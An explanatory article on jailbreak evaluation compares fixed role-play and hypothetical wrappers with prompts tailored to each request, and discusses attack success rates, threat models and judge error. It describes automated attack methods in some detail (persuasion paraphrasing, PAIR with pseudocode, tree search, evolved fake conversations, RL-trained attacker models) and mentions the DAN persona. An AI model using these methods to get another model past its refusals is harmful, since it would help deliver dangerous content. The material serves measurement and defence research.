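# Fixed role-play and hypothetical wrappers compared with tailored prompts in jailbreak evaluation

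## What a jailbreak test measures

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Developers, academics and outside testers run jailbreak tests to find out how often this happens. They collect harmful requests, disguise them, send them to a model and count the harmful answers. They usually report the count as a percentage, called the attack success rate (ASR), which people use to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works.

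Many jailbreak tests disguise every request by inserting it into the same role-play scene or hypothetical frame. Someone determined to get an answer can write a new prompt for each request. A test built on a single frame may therefore underestimate what that person could get, though whether it does depends on what the figure is meant to measure.

### From request to rate

Suppose a model's developer forbids it to answer the made-up request "Explain how to open lock X without the key". In a test, this request would be one item on a list, and the choice of items affects the result. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested about 12,000 prompts on 12 models. They kept the prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely and ranked them by how many models had responded safely. Two reviewers then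 picked 24 requests for each of 11 kinds of harm, favouring short and direct ones. Most models turn down the resulting 264 requests, but some do not.

Next the tester turns the request into a prompt. Sending the request unchanged gives a baseline, while an attack rewrites it or wraps it in other text. The tester sends the prompt to the target model, whose resistance is being tested, and collects a set number of responses. The MLCommons team allowed one response per prompt, in a fresh conversation with no follow-up.

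The response is then classified as a success or failure by a judge, which can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. The attack succeeds if the target explains how to open lock X and fails if the target declines. A few paragraphs on the history of locks are harder to classify. The MLCommons judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the forbidden act as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation. Neutral history with no usable detail would get a 1 on both, so it would count as a failed attack.

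The last step is a division, and testers use different denominators. MLCommons divides the number of violating responses by the number of all responses under attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives another common form, which counts a request as broken if the judge marks any of its responses, up to some maximum, as a success. The two rates can differ a lot. If a tester tries the lock request under all eleven attacks that MLCommons scored and one works, that adds one success and ten failures to a rate over responses, but a single success to a rate over requests. Pooled over eight models, the MLCommons rates over responses are 18.65% under attack and 11.08% for the plain requests, though judge errors are large enough that neither number is a precise estimate.

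### One frame for every request, or one for each

Kim, Na and Choi (2025), in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, define a fixed template, called a "fixed wrapper" here, as static text with a slot in a set place, where only the request in the slot varies. A role-play wrapper for the lock request would be a paragraph, written without locks in mind, that casts the model as a character and ends with the request word for word. The next request, perhaps about forging a signature, would go at the end of the same paragraph.

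A tailored prompt has a frame written for a particular request. Its writer might invent a situation in which a question about locks comes up naturally and phrase the question to fit, but would need a different situation for forging a signature. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack as a transformation τ that turns a request *q* into a prompt τ(*q*). A fixed wrapper applies the same τ to every request, which they call a universal attack. Tailoring allows a different τ for each *q*, which they call goal-specific.

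Tailoring gives the tester less control. A fixed wrapper is easy to reproduce and contains the listed request unchanged. When a writer or a model rewrites the whole prompt, the harmful intent may be lost, as Kim and colleagues point out. If a prompt about lock X becomes a general question about how locks work, a full answer is no evidence about the original request. Kim and colleagues built a hybrid that keeps a template's layout but weaves the request through it. To check it, they asked GPT-4o which of 22 requests each prompt contained, and it picked the right one 86.59% of the time. The check is not very independent, because GPT-4o had also written the prompts, yet it still missed roughly one in seven.

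Writing a prompt for one request also differs from revising it after seeing how the target responds. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, classifies attacks by whether they use feedback from the target. If a language model rewrites the lock request once without seeing the target's response, the attack is static, however well the result fits the request. A program that sends a prompt, reads the refusal and tries again is making a dynamic attack, more often called "adaptive". An attack can also be adaptive without being tailored to a request, as when a tester keeps revising one wrapper against the target until it works on most of the list.

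The best-known evidence against static tests comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025). *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Using methods adjusted to each defence and ample computing power, it achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. This is a strong reason to distrust a low score from a stock set of attack prompts, but much weaker evidence about tailoring, because the wording of the prompts, the use of feedback and the amount of effort all changed at once.

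### What "context" refers to

"Context" has at least three uses in this field, so the claim that a wrapper fails because it ignores context is ambiguous. Sometimes the word means the request. Chouldechova and colleagues use it for the types of goal an attacker has, and in that sense the role-play wrapper ignores context because its character has nothing to do with locks.

"Context" sometimes means the target model together with its defences. A prompt may work on a model behind a particular filter and fail on every other model. The attackers in the study of 12 defences tailored their prompts to both the model and its defences.

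The result of a jailbreak test can also depend on the deployment setting. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, distinguishes a model from the systems people build on it, and notes that one model can underpin many systems with different risk profiles. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared attack prompts against seven models in their default state. They then replayed the same prompts after adding a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message. They used five system prompts, each describing a personality and unrelated to safety. The success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, while that of a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Plain requests without an attack succeeded 0% of the time in every setting.

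In 18 of 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate above the default. This count overstates the effect because it compares the highest of five rates with a single default rate. The models are also small and old. But a swing of 56 points is hard to attribute to this way of counting, so a success rate applies to a particular combination of model, attack and setting. A tester who changes the setting along with the prompt cannot tell which change affected the rate.

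### The rate as an estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate (ASR) to the result of a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. These percentages are facts about the patients in the trial. The claim that the new treatment is better is about patients outside the trial, and the percentages only estimate survival rates in that larger population. Similarly, an ASR is a fact about one list of requests, one run and one judge. People quote it as an estimate of something more general, which the paper calls the attack success probability.

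To say what that probability is, a tester needs what they call a probabilistic threat model. "Threat model" is the security profession's term for a description of the attacker one is worried about. Theirs has three components:

- success criteria *s*, a rule that settles which responses to which requests really are undesirable;
- a goal distribution *D*, which covers the requests an attacker might make and how likely each one is;
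- conditions *C* on the attack, such as the attacker's resources, information and access.

A tester has none of these directly to hand. The judge stands in for *s*, the list of requests for *D*, and the attack as somebody actually ran it for an attack under *C*. For the lock request, *s* would be an expert's considered ruling on whether the response breaks the developer's policy, and the judge is a cheap approximation to that ruling. For a wrapper *w*, a target model *m* and one attempt per request, the attack success probability is

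α(*w*) = Pr[ *s*( *m*(*w*(*q*)), *q* ) = 1 ], with *q* drawn from *D*.

α is the chance that a randomly drawn request, put in the wrapper and sent to the target, gets a response that truly counts as a success.

On this account, two success rates are worth comparing if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. It would not make sense to compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, yet jailbreak papers have compared an attack with one try per request to an attack with several hundred. The second is measurement validity, which means that the observed rate measures the probability it stands for. An inaccurate judge or a bad list of requests undermines this validity.

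Lists of test requests that include some a model may acceptably answer are common. A model that explains how to open lock X has not failed if any hardware shop would explain it too. In a large comparison of jailbreak methods, Junjie Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 for ten requests about "political activities". Chouldechova and colleagues checked those requests against the OpenAI policy likely in force at the time and found that answering one would be a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) raises a similar doubt about JBB-Behaviors, a popular set of 100 requests. Some newer models answer a few of its plain requests without any attack, possibly because those requests no longer breach updated policies.

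A precise success rule does not ensure that a test measures behaviour that is actually undesirable. In an example from the paper on measurement, one could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly.

### An attacker and a budget

A fixed-wrapper rate can meet all these standards and still be far too low as an estimate of what a stronger attacker would achieve. With a sound judge and a sensible list of requests, it is a good estimate of α(*w*), the chance that this wrapper succeeds on a request, and a longer list would only make the estimate more precise. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) similarly describes rates from a single version of an attack as "not wrong, but incomplete".

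A small example shows where the shortfall can come from. Suppose there are ten requests and two wrappers, and the first wrapper breaks requests 1 to 4 while the second breaks requests 4 to 7. Each wrapper scores 40%. An attacker who always picked the right wrapper for the request would score 70%. For any set of transformations *T*,

max over τ in *T* of Pr[τ breaks *q*] ≤ Pr[at least one τ in *T* breaks *q*],

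so the best single wrapper can never beat a perfect choice made request by request.

The inequality assumes that the attacker makes a perfect choice from *T*. That requires either foresight or trying everything in *T*, which uses more attempts. Someone who writes one tailored prompt for lock X and sends it once may write a clumsy one that does worse than a good wrapper. Only experiments can show how real tailored prompts perform.

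In the MLCommons results, Maple and colleagues recorded fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests for three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6). The models may have recognised the form of the attacks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have misread disguised responses. If the judge's errors don't explain the result, an attacker would on average have obtained more unsafe responses from those models by asking plainly. The pooled rate for the attacks would then accurately measure how often they worked, but underestimate how often even someone with no technique could get an unsafe response.

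A claim that a fixed wrapper understates attack success must therefore specify an attacker *A*, with stated knowledge, skill and access to the target's responses, and a budget *B*, in attempts, computing power, money or working hours. The amount of understatement is then α(*A*, *B*) − α(*w*). This difference has a clear meaning only if both terms use the same success criteria, requests, target and setting.

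Published tests assume very different attackers. The MLCommons attacker is an outsider who can submit one prompt and cannot retry. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) limits the number of strategies and the conversational turns per strategy, and measures the probability of a jailbreak within those limits. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume large computing resources, because they want to know whether a defence holds at all, not how hard it is to break. Nearly any fixed wrapper might look weak compared with that attacker's methods, and the comparison would be of limited use to a company worried mainly about casual misuse.

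Timm and colleagues combined known jailbreak techniques at random and looked for combinations that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had experts choose combinations from the same pool of techniques. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations met the threshold, compared with 385 of 500 chosen by experts. Neither method used the target model's responses to refine the combinations. No combination from either method met the threshold on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

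## How fixed role-play and hypothetical wrappers are used

Most fixed wrappers give the model a character to play, place the request in a story, present it as hypothetical, or supply a respectable reason for asking. The request itself is usually still stated openly.

### The common frames

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families by how they get around a model's safeguards. One family, which covers impersonation and fictional scenarios, includes role-play, fictional framing, hypotheticals and benign context framing. Role-play prompts ask the model to act as someone, such as a criminal or an AI without rules. Fictional framing puts the request into a story, a joke or an imagined scene. A hypothetical is the simplest form of fictional framing, a supposition with no plot. Benign context framing gives the request a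 harmless-looking purpose, such as academic research or a controlled experiment.

A fixed wrapper has to serve every request, so its persona has to be someone who will answer anything, rather than a locksmith chosen to suit a question about a particular lock. A purpose wrapper can mention a research project but not its topic.

These frames are popular with people who attack models by hand. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, and labelled the techniques in the resulting 1,364 conversations. Role-play and fiction techniques appeared in 51% of the conversations. The attacks succeeded in 15.1% of those conversations, compared with 6.4% of conversations that used no technique. The comparison is rough because the students chose their own techniques, often combined several, and usually took more than one turn.

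### Why a frame can change the answer

In 2023 Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed "competing objectives" as an explanation for why jailbreaks work, and later papers often cite it. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, but also to refuse harmful requests. These objectives rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreak prompt makes them conflict, and the model sometimes complies. In a role-play wrapper, a refusal breaks character, so the model can't both play the part and decline the request.

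Giarrusso and colleagues apply the idea of competing objectives more narrowly, to a different family of prompts, which give the model conflicting goals, for example by forbidding refusals or dictating the first words of the answer. Well-known role-play wrappers can contain such instructions too. DAN, short for "do anything now", combines them with a fictional persona, and it succeeded in 7 of the 22 student conversations that used it. The persona may therefore contribute less to the wrapper's success than it appears to.

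In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined which parts of four role-play wrappers mattered. They divided each wrapper into three segments: a persona, a scenario around the request, and a closing segment with the task, rules and output instructions. They then tested all eight combinations of these segments on the same requests. A segment's effect depended on which others were present, and one that had little effect alone could matter in combination. Testing the segments separately could therefore understate the effect of the whole wrapper.

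Chowdhury and colleagues also wrote a harmless counterpart to every harmful request, with the same topic and form, and compared the model's internal activity on the two. The difference stayed strong at the words of the request even when the wrapper succeeded, but it shrank at the last tokens (the word fragments a model processes) before the answer. When they edited the activity there to restore the difference, the models refused again. This fits the idea of competing objectives quite well, since the wrapper leaves the distinction between harmful and harmless requests largely intact but weakens its influence on the answer. The evidence comes from three families of models and mostly from wrappers that the researchers wrote themselves.

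### From one wrapper to a grid

Testers usually put every request into every wrapper and send each resulting prompt to every model a set number of times. With *W* wrappers, *Q* requests, *M* models and *R* repeats, this produces *W* × *Q* × *M* × *R* responses to judge.

In an early study, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) paired each of 78 jailbreak prompts with each of 40 questions. They collected the prompts from a public website, and nearly all of them used some form of pretending. They wrote the questions themselves, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited. They ran every combination five times on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries, and judged the answers by hand.

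Two of the eight uses, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, can't show whether a jailbreak works, because GPT-4 answered those questions every time without one. Excluding them lowers the share of attempts that produced prohibited answers from a baseline of 29.0% to 5.3% with plain questions, and from 74.6% to 66.1% with wrapped ones.

On GPT-3.5, success varied with the pattern of the prompt and the type of request. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for four of the ten patterns that Liu and colleagues distinguished. "Unlawful practices" covers requests such as unqualified medical or legal advice. The last column pools the six uses that GPT-4 restricted.

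| Pattern | Prompts | Illegal activities | Harmful content | Unlawful practices | Six uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character role play | 70 | 87.9 | 79.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| Research experiment | 2 | 100 | 100 | 54.0 | 90.3 |
| Translation | 1 | 100 | 100 | 36.0 | 86.0 |
| Program execution | 2 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 42.0 | 58.7 |

The research prompts worked better than role play on illegal activities but worse on unlawful practices, so no single ranking of the patterns held for every type of request. The table is better evidence about particular prompts than about patterns, because one or two prompts can't represent all research or translation frames, and a prompt could count under several patterns at once. Both models are also long out of date.

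### A full example from 2026

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used a grid to study how the choice of fine-tuning objective affects a model's safeguards. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on specialised material, and this can weaken its safeguards even when the material is harmless. The researchers compared six objectives, the formulas that training tries to optimise, while keeping the data, starting model and optimisation settings fixed. They trained their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on school mathematics, engineering, legal reasoning or cybersecurity, using 25,000 to 800,000 tokens.

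They tested every version in the same way. The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and each request went through five fixed transformations:

- the DAN persona;
- a one-line role as an unrestricted assistant;
- a request for an encyclopaedia article on the topic;
- an instruction to translate the request into Zulu and then respond to it;
- an instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable sentence.

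Only the first two are strictly role play. The paper describes all five as "low-effort" attacks. The texts did not change between models, budgets or objectives, and the same classifier judged every answer.

Success rates on the main model, averaged over the attacks and training budgets, ranged from 6.8% to 12.4%. The clearest difference between training objectives was on the mathematics data, where the success rate was 6.8% with ORPO and 11.5% with KL-regularised fine-tuning. ORPO adds a comparison between safe and unsafe answers to ordinary supervised training, while the KL method penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. On each of the other three datasets, all six objectives were within 1.6 points of one another, inside the margins of error.

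Vennemeyer and colleagues' main finding is that the six objectives left the model about equally vulnerable after little training, but with more training, vulnerability rose most steeply under ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They also report that models trained with these two objectives were consistently more vulnerable across datasets, but their own averages don't support this. On the mathematics data, supervised fine-tuning had the second-lowest rate of the six (8.5%) and DPO the third-lowest (9.1%).

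The wrappers serve as a common test for comparing training methods. These rates do not estimate what a determined attacker would get from the models, and the paper lists adaptive attackers as untested.

### The case for fixed wrappers

A fixed wrapper is useful for that purpose because every model receives identical text. Training with six objectives on four datasets produces 24 models at each training budget. If an attacker model, a language model that writes jailbreak prompts, had written new prompts for each of them, it might have done better against some than others, by luck or because its style happened to suit them. The tester could have mistaken this for a difference in safety. With fixed wrappers, any difference in the results comes from the models, apart from chance and errors by the judge.

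Fixed wrappers are also easy to reuse exactly. Another team needs only the wrappers, the requests, the judge and the model settings, and doesn't have to rebuild an attacker model. Liu and colleagues paid $402 for their 31,200 queries, or about 1.3 cents each, not counting the time people spent reading answers. This low cost makes very large grids possible. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) drew 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from 150 small models, about 9.6 million responses in all. Writing new prompts for every model at that scale would take much more work.

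Identical prompts also make small differences easier to detect, because the tester can compare two models request by request. Suppose a tester puts 100 requests in one wrapper and sends them to models A and B, once each:

| | B answers | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A answers** | 18 | 12 |
| **A refuses** | 2 | 68 |

Model A answers 30 requests and model B answers 20, a difference of 10 points. If the two models had faced separate lists of 100 requests, the standard error of that difference would be

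√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 6.1 points,

and the 95% interval would run from about −2 to 22 points, which includes no difference at all. But 86 of the 100 requests had the same outcome on both models, so only the other 14 carry information about which model is safer. The paired standard error is

√(12 + 2 − (12 − 2)² / 100) / 100 ≈ 3.6 points,

which gives an interval from about 3 to 17 points. To match this precision with separate lists, the tester would need about 285 requests per model.

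Tailored prompts can share some of these benefits. A tester with one prewritten prompt per request can send the same set to every model and pair the results in the same way. Only attacks that generate different prompts for different models prevent this pairing. A fixed wrapper also keeps its text constant across requests, which is why Chowdhury and colleagues could remove a segment and measure its contribution.

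### Where the design breaks down

A wrapper that works for one request may not fit another. The encyclopaedia wrapper in *Objective Matters* calls for a topic, but the request about lock X is an instruction, so the combined prompt reads oddly. If the model responds with a confused article on locks, the attack has failed for reasons that have little to do with safeguards. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem with the program-execution prompts, where ChatGPT sometimes explained the code instead of answering the question inside it. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 published attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that smaller models could look safer than larger ones because they often failed to follow complicated jailbreak instructions.

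Chang and colleagues give a way to measure how much the fit matters. Part of their test set consists of 1,212 prompts, each of which puts one of 300 requests into one of 91 templates. That is only about 4% of the possible pairings, but both templates and requests recur often enough to separate their effects. For each model, the rate of non-refusal for template *t* and request *q* splits into

*v*(*t*, *q*) = *m* + *a*(*t*) + *b*(*q*) + *e*(*t*, *q*).

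Here *m* is the model's average, *a* is the template's general strength, *b* is the model's general readiness to answer the request, and *e* is the effect specific to that pairing of template and request. If the fit between the two didn't matter, *e* would be noise.

Chang and colleagues compared models that shared one pretraining run, the long first stage of training on ordinary text, with models trained on the same data in separate runs. Models that shared a run agreed more closely on which of these prompts worked, with a correlation 0.210 higher. After removing *a* and *b*, the gap grew to 0.525, so the success of particular pairings follows a stable pattern, rather than noise, that is largely specific to one pretraining run. People who tailor prompts try to exploit this part of the variation, which a fixed wrapper averages over.

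The best wrapper for one model may also not be the best for another. The strongest of the 91 templates on one model was also the strongest on the other in 67% of model pairs when only the random order of the later safety training changed, but in just 27% when the pretraining run changed. These models have only a billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for large ones, but they are a reason not to choose a wrapper on one model and treat it as the worst case for all.

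Developers can also train on public wrappers. Chang and colleagues had to discard some benchmark prompts because their public safety training data already contained them. A refusal of such a prompt may show only that the model has learned to refuse that text. In the *JailMeter* tests, attack success rates generally fell on newer models, most clearly within a single family. Either better general safeguards or familiarity with the published attacks could explain this decline, and also the near-zero success rates of static templates on some 2026 models. To separate the two explanations, a tester needs prompts that the developer has not seen.

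DAN is a less clear example of this ageing than it is often taken to be. In tests by Liu and colleagues, version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts and version 9.0 in all 200. They attribute the failures of older versions to countermeasures by OpenAI. However, they date versions 5.0 and 7.0 to the same day, and version 7.0 succeeded 196 times. Differences between the prompts may therefore explain more of the gap than age does.

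#### Changes to a line of the prompt

Even a new wrapper is only one version of its frame, and a slightly different version can give a different result. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 520 harmful requests. They switched parts of the prompt on and off and checked whether the answers' harm scores changed by more than chance. One attack was a fixed emotional-blackmail wrapper, in which the user predicts a disaster if the model does not help. A separate line told the model how to begin if it knew the answer and gave it a stock sentence to use if it did not.

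Removing that line cut the wrapper's success rate from 85% to 49% on a version of the model Zephyr trained by supervised fine-tuning, but raised it from 9% to 23% on a version trained further with DPO. Both changes were statistically significant. With the line included, the DPO version of Zephyr looked safer than a Mistral model trained partly on harmlessness data, at 9% against 17%, but without it the Mistral model looked safer, at 0.9% against 23%. This is a problem for the argument from control, because each comparison used identical prompts for both models, yet the two comparisons ranked the models in opposite order.

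Such changes added or removed whole instructions, though Machado and colleagues call them small. Given competing objectives, an instruction about how to begin an answer would be expected to matter. Their results provide little evidence about the effect of rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

#### An unrelated system prompt

Park and colleagues come closer to testing that, although they reworded the system prompt and kept the attack fixed. As described in the previous section, they replayed finished attack prompts on models given a personality, and success rates varied by up to 56 points. For Llama-2-13B, they also had GPT-4o paraphrase each personality description and kept ten paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning. The attack success rate with the agreeable personality was 6% using the original description and averaged 18.4% across the paraphrases. The paraphrases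 had a higher average rate than the original for all five personalities, but the ranking of the personalities stayed the same. Both the meaning of the system prompt and its exact wording therefore affected the success rate.

They then replaced the personalities with 15 ordinary role prompts that users had shared online, such as "English tutor" and "data analyst", and kept the attack and its 50 requests the same. Llama-2-7B complied with 2% of the requests when it had no system prompt, and with 10% to 86% under the role prompts. Its highest rate was under a creative writing coach prompt. Llama-2-13B complied with 14% when it had no system prompt, and with 4% to 64% under the role prompts. The smaller model looked safer without a system prompt, but the attack succeeded more often on it than on the larger model under 13 of the 15 role prompts. A developer who used the no-prompt figures to choose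 between the two for a tutoring product could easily pick the less safe one.

The attack in these comparisons used the target's own token probabilities to optimise each prompt, rather than a role-play wrapper. Prompts tuned this finely may be more sensitive to a change of setting than a plain persona or story. The results also depended on the requests. On two other lists of requests, scored by a simpler judge that looks for refusal phrases, the same attack never succeeded against Llama-2-7B, either by default or under any of the five personalities.

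## How a prompt is written for one request

Tailoring a prompt means choosing, for each request, who appears to be asking, why they are asking and how they would phrase the request. A person can do this by hand, but in large tests an attacker model usually does it. The published methods differ mainly in how much that model learns about the target. They range from giving it no information about the target to training it directly against the target.

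### Rewriting the request once

The simplest method produces "persuasive adversarial prompts", or PAP. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin et al., 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as logical appeal, expert endorsement and storytelling. The attacker model receives a request and the name of a technique, and returns a paraphrase that uses the technique to make the request sound reasonable. Storytelling, for example, would make the question about lock X part of an anecdote about that lock.

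Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write the paraphrases. They used only 120 training examples, three for each technique, all based on a single request. The fine-tuned model then wrote 33,600 prompts for 42 new requests, and 92.9% of the prompts applied the intended technique correctly. The best technique depended on the request. Logical appeal worked well for requests about practising law without a licence and less well for political campaigning, while the opposite was true of appeals to negative emotions.

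The paraphrasing model does not take the target's responses as input, but the main test still used them in two ways. Zeng and colleagues trained a second paraphrasing model on 230 prompts that had worked on GPT-3.5. For each request, they also tried the techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until a judge gave a response the highest harm score. They allowed ten passes through all 40 techniques, so a request could get up to 400 responses before it counted as a failure. Their success rates of 92% or more on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from this test.

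Later users of PAP often allow far fewer attempts. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), which builds safety benchmarks from automated attacks, used only the five most effective techniques and wrote one prompt with each. A result reported as PAP can therefore be based on five prompts per request or on 400.

### Revising after a refusal

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, gives the attacker model the target's responses. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. The attacker model starts with the request, instructions that describe a general approach, and a few worked examples. After each failure it receives the response and the judge's verdict, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and produces a new prompt. In outline:

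```
PAIR, one stream, for request q

give the attacker model q and one of three instruction templates
history = empty
repeat up to K times:
    prompt   = attacker model (history)
    response = target model (prompt), in a fresh conversation
    verdict  = judge (prompt, response)
    if verdict is "jailbreak": return prompt and stop
    add prompt, response and verdict to history
return "none found"
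```

The attacker model keeps the whole history, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. To limit the cost, the search runs *N* streams in parallel with up to *K* rounds in each, so a request can draw at most *N* × *K* responses. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of three rounds, for a maximum of 90. Against Vicuna-13B, a small open model, a successful search took 34 seconds on average and cost about three cents.

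PAIR runs many short streams because jailbreaks were most likely to appear in the first or second round. The attacker model writes a first-round prompt for the specific request, before it has seen any response from the target. Some of PAIR's success therefore comes from drafting 30 different prompts and would remain if the attacker model never revised them.

The search stops once the judge accepts a response as a jailbreak, so the judge's errors affect how long the search runs as well as its result. Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 responses. They chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, because it wrongly accepted only 7% of the failed attacks. But it also missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so a PAIR search can continue after finding a working prompt, or even be recorded as a failure. A lenient judge can end the search too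 early by accepting a failed attack, and each extra attempt is another chance for this error.

### Searching along several lines

Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, extends PAIR by following several lines of revision at once and dropping the poor ones. As Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Tree of Attacks*, each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes *b* revisions of every prompt still in play.
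2. A second model, the evaluator, discards revisions that no longer ask for the same thing as the request.
3. The target responds to the rest, and the evaluator scores each response from 1 to 10.
4. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise the *w* prompts with the highest scores go on to the next round, for up to *d* rounds.

PAIR is the special case in which *b* is 1 and the evaluator discards nothing. Mehrotra and colleagues set *b* to 4, and *w* and *d* to 10. With these settings, TAP sends at most 4 prompts in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each later round, so the total stays under *b* × *w* × *d* = 400. Most searches ended much earlier, and the average on GPT-4 Turbo was 22.5 responses per request. This count doesn't include calls to the attacker model and the evaluator, which also cost money. Mehrotra and colleagues put the cost of running TAP against commercial models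 at less than $3 per request.

They also tested what each part of the method contributes, using 50 requests on GPT-4 Turbo:

| Version | Requests broken | Average responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without discarding off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

The version without branching had 40 separate runs at each request and still succeeded on far fewer requests. Trying several revisions of a promising prompt was more effective than restarting a single line of revisions many times. The first two rows differ by only six requests, too few to show that discarding off-topic prompts raises the success rate, but discarding them required far fewer responses. Off-topic prompts waste responses and can also displace prompts that still make the original request from the ten kept for the next round.

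### Evolving a whole conversation

PAP, PAIR and TAP each produce a single message. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, May 2026) instead produces a simulated conversation, in which the attacker model writes both the user's messages and the target's supposed replies. The whole conversation, ending with the harmful request, goes to the target in one call. This requires an API that accepts such a history, because users of an ordinary chat window cannot write the model's side.

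The search is evolutionary, so new attempts build on the more successful earlier ones. For each request, the program keeps a pool of earlier conversations with their scores. At every step, it takes at most two of them as examples and randomly picks one of five kinds of framing: a professional role, a narrative, added background, a diagnosis of something that went wrong, or an explanation of how a process works. The attacker model receives the request, the framing, and the examples with the judge's written reasons for their scores, then writes a new conversation. A small model filters out plain refusals, and a larger one scores the remaining responses from 0 to 5. The search ends for each request when a response scores 5 or after 100 attempts.

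To draw examples, the program groups the earlier conversations by score and chooses group *i* with probability

*p*ᵢ = 0.9 × exp(*s*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ) + 0.1/*n*,

where *s*ᵢ is the group's score on a normalised scale, *n* is the number of groups, and τ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. The second term keeps the search from settling too early on one idea. With five groups, even the lowest-scoring one has at least a 2% chance.

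Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tested 50 requests and counted a response as a success if it scored 4 or more, meaning it gave a nearly complete set of harmful instructions. The method succeeded on every request with three open models and on 90% with the fourth, gpt-oss-120B, up from only 40% after ten attempts. Role play was the least productive of the five framings. Across the four models, it was the first framing to reach a score of 4 in 22 cases, compared with 43 for the diagnosis framing.

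Of 40 conversations that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120B, 70% scored at least 4 when replayed unchanged on GPT-5 and 70% on Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% did on Claude Opus 4.7. The conversations fitted their requests equally well on all three models, so fitting the request did not make up for failing to adapt the conversation to the target model.

A further test checked whether the conversational form matters or only the content. The same text scored a 4 on 73.5% of requests on average when flattened into one message, compared with 97.5% as a conversation. This comparison favours the conversation, because the search had selected these texts for working in that form. On gpt-oss-120B, the last message alone scored a 4 on 48% of requests, whereas the listed requests never did when sent unchanged. The attacker model also rewrites that last message, so rewording probably explains much of this difference.

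### Training the attacker model

In the methods above, the attacker model itself stays the same during the search, and only the text it receives changes. Reinforcement learning changes the model. It writes prompts for a set of training requests, the target responds, and a scorer turns each response into a reward. Training then adjusts the attacker model so that prompts like the rewarded ones become more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, writes a group of prompts for the same request and compares each prompt's reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of its group:

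advantage of prompt *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes the attacker model more likely to write prompts with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others. If every prompt in a group fails equally, all the advantages are zero and the request contributes nothing to training, so a target that refuses everything is hard to train against. Training stops when the budget runs out or the reward stops rising. The resulting attacker model can write prompts for new requests, so most of the computation happens before the test begins.

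In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained a separate attacker model against each of five open reasoning models. The jailbreak experiments used 200 requests, half for training and half for testing. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded almost every time against all five models.

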